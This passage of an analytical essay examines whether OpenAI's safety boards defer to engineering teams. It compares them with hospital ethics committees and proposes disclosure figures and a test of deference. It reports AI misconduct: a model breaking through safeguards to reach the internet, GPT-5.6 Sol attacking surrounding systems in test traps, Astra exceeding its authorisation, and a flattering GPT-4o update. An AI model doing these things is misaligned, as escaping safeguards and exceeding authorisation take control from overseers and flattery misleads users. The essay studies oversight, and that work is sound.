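In the months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, and delayed Astra, a model that might have Critical cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its expanded monitoring used extra computing equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitored. In September it again paused training of its most advanced models, and on September 28 it announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

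These decisions show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes accept a delay. They are poor evidence about its boards, because OpenAI did not attribute any of them to a board.

| Decision | Date | Who decided, on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays of models | Before May 12, 2026 | The SSC requested them, and management did not push back |
| Other delays while the SSC waited for data | Before May 12, 2026 | The SSC, indirectly |
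| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Announced August 18 | The company, with no board named |
| Hold on the largest training run | Until August 28 | The company, with no board named |
| Delay of Astra | August | The company, following its Preparedness Framework |
| Second pause in training the most advanced models | Late September | The company, with no board named |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | September 28 | The company, after its researchers raised concerns |

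The SAG presumably helped classify Astra as Critical, though OpenAI did not mention the group when it announced the classification. OpenAI delayed Astra partly to follow the Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models.

OpenAI restarted the large training run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Within about a month, it disclosed that its latest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review of past activity had found other cases nobody had noticed at the time. Somebody had judged those safeguards good enough, but it is not public whether a board tested that judgement and got it wrong, accepted the engineers' assurances, or was never asked.

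GPT-6.1 Astra is another difficulty for the argument. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI held the model back because of concerns raised by its own researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks, which Jain described as a trade-off.

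If managers accepted the researchers' view simply because they trusted them, that was also deference, and it made the company more cautious. A hospital committee usually hears from one doctor in charge of the patient, but an AI board may hear from both a team that wants to launch and a safety team that doesn't. Whether deference is dangerous therefore depends on which team the board defers to.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

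On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. In a post-mortem published the following month, OpenAI explained that the update had done well on its standard tests and that a small trial suggested users liked it. The company had no specific test for flattery that could have backed up the testers' concerns. It began to withdraw the update on April 28.

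OpenAI admitted that launching had been "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measured results looked good. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over similar problems suggests the promise had some effect, though by then the company was also under far more public pressure.

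This case is weaker evidence of deference than it first appears, because the people who decided to launch overrode specialists, which is almost the opposite of deferring to expertise. They trusted measurements that left out the problem. A review board that relied on the same measurements might well have approved the update without deferring to anyone. The case therefore supports the part of the argument about shared evidence.

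It also isn't clear that any board took part, since a chatbot that praises bad ideas would not normally fall under the Preparedness Framework.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to a New York Times report carried by DT Next, executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response. Their concern proved accurate, because OpenAI did not run its monitors of models' reasoning on the evaluations that led to the attack.

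Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes any security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. The Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had seen messages between the employees and executives. But the claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, and a company this large probably receives many warnings that turn out to be wrong.

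The executives appear to have put the schedule first, but this does not show that a board deferred to them, because there is no sign that the SAG or the SSC saw the emails. If neither did, the boards had no chance to side with the employees.

A decision in June comes closer to deference. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The evaluation continued. OpenAI has not explained whether whoever received that advice questioned it carefully or simply accepted it.

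Outside security researchers also found that personal contacts helped. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, told the Times that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, and friends at the company. Pusateri said OpenAI acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised. If Wardle's account is right, the company gave the report more weight because of who was asking, though the evidence had not changed.

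### The three dismissed researchers

To test a team's account, a board needs employees who will tell it when the account is wrong. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about whether the dismissals were meant to protect secrets or to warn critics.

The researchers set out their side in a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within the company's norms and did not leak to the press. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR,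 but gave no examples. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

OpenAI told Wang it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

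OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express quotes OpenAI's research leaders as writing that a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company also said the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

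According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages with that person on Signal, a messaging app (Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). Someone passing on secrets might do that, but so might anyone who cares about privacy. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

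Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can raise a valid concern and also break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

The dispute is relevant to review boards because Balesni says he was coordinating with board members and senior executives on keeping models monitorable. The letter also mentions rumours inside OpenAI about the sharing of a "board-level memo", an allegation the company never put to the three. This does not establish that OpenAI dismissed anyone for talking to a director, but an employee who hears such rumours may decide it is safer not to write to a director.

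There is some evidence that staff could speak openly before the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues note that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a public petition calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is less risky than telling the SSC that one's own manager left something out of a report.

The SSC could help settle the matter without publishing secrets. It could examine which rules applied at the time, what each researcher shared, and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from people who raised no concerns. It could then announce whether the dismissals were consistent with how the company treats everyone else. OpenAI's public reply came from its research leaders, who did not mention any such review.

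### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

Even if doctors' colleagues do defer to them, AI boards differ from hospital committees in ways that could make the problem better or worse.

A leader on the SAG who holds shares in OpenAI could gain a great deal from a successful launch, whereas one patient's treatment will hardly affect a hospital committee member's income. The stakes may rise soon, because OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier. Self-interest is a different problem from deference, because a member who wants the share price to rise may approve a launch against the safety team's advice. Rules on conflicts of interest would help more than additional evidence, which will not necessarily change that member's mind.

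One decision by an AI board can also affect far more people. A futility case concerns one patient and a family, while more than a billion people use ChatGPT. We might therefore expect more scrutiny, since a company can spend months on a single release. But that also leaves few decisions to learn from. If the SSC had objected to two of 20 releases, and those 20 were typical, its agreement rate would be 90%, with a margin of error from about 70% to 97%. A rate of 70% would match the Texas committees, while a rate of 97% would mean the board hardly ever objects.

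Medicine has more established standards than AI, at least on medical questions. Doctors largely agree on how to read a scan, and a specialist from another hospital can check the reading. *Not For Private Gain* complains that OpenAI, by contrast, improvised its safeguards for Astra.

One of OpenAI's tests for Astra used traps in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, and there is no agreed standard for how much a perfect score should reassure a reviewer. Within a month, the company was holding back Astra's next version, partly because the model had trouble staying within its authorisation.

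The lack of standards may lead board members to rely more on whoever ran the tests, because they have nothing else to compare the results with. It may also make them feel freer to object, because nobody has decades of experience with a kind of model that did not exist last year.

OpenAI's managers can overrule its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) whether the group wants to release a model or hold it, so the final decision is poor evidence of whether the SAG deferred to engineers. By contrast, a Texas doctor who wanted legal protection for ending treatment needed the committee to agree.

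Under this arrangement, the SAG's members may also defer to the chief executive, because they may worry more about contradicting the chief executive than about contradicting an engineer. Studies of doctors and their colleagues offer little guidance on this.

### Figures a company would have to publish

To let outsiders measure deference, a company would need to publish at least these figures for each of its review boards:

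- How many releases and incidents qualified for review, how many the board reviewed, and who exempted the rest.
- What the team under review recommended in each case, what the board recommended, and what management decided.
- How often the board asked for evidence that the team had not supplied, and how often this changed its recommendation.
- How long each delay lasted, what conditions the board set, and whether the company met them before release.
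- How many members changed their minds after hearing from the team.
- How many concerns employees took directly to the board, and how many of those employees had left the company a year later.
- How many approved models later caused incidents that the board had considered unlikely.

The recommendations are the most important of these. With them, readers could calculate separate agreement rates for cases in which the team wanted to launch and cases in which it wanted to wait. A board that nearly always agreed with teams that wanted to launch, but often overruled teams that wanted to wait, would be favouring launches rather than deferring to experts.

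Companies could protect their secrets by leaving out model names and publishing a year late. A competitor would gain almost nothing from learning that a board had delayed two of 23 releases, one by nine days and the other by 31. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose some of this information, including when the SSC used its powers and how it learned of incidents. The natural place for these disclosures would be the annual public report that OpenAI must produce on its mission.

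Even complete figures would not fully show whether boards defer to teams or agree with them for good reason, because teams presumably recommend holding back the more dangerous models. The company could distinguish the two with matched case files, as suggested earlier for hospitals. It would give reviewers identical evidence about a model, but half the files would include a recommendation to release it and the other half a recommendation to wait.

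Suppose reviewers copy the recommendation in a share *d* of cases and otherwise approve a release with probability *r*. Their approval rates would then be:

- With a recommendation to release: d + (1 − d)r
- With a recommendation to wait: (1 − d)r

The difference between the two approval rates is exactly *d*. If reviewers approved 85% of the files that recommended release and 55% of those that recommended waiting, they would be copying the recommendation 30% of the time. With 50 independent judgements of each kind, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish a board that copies a third of its decisions from one that copies none. Reviewers would have to see only one version of each file, and they might try harder if they knew they were being tested.
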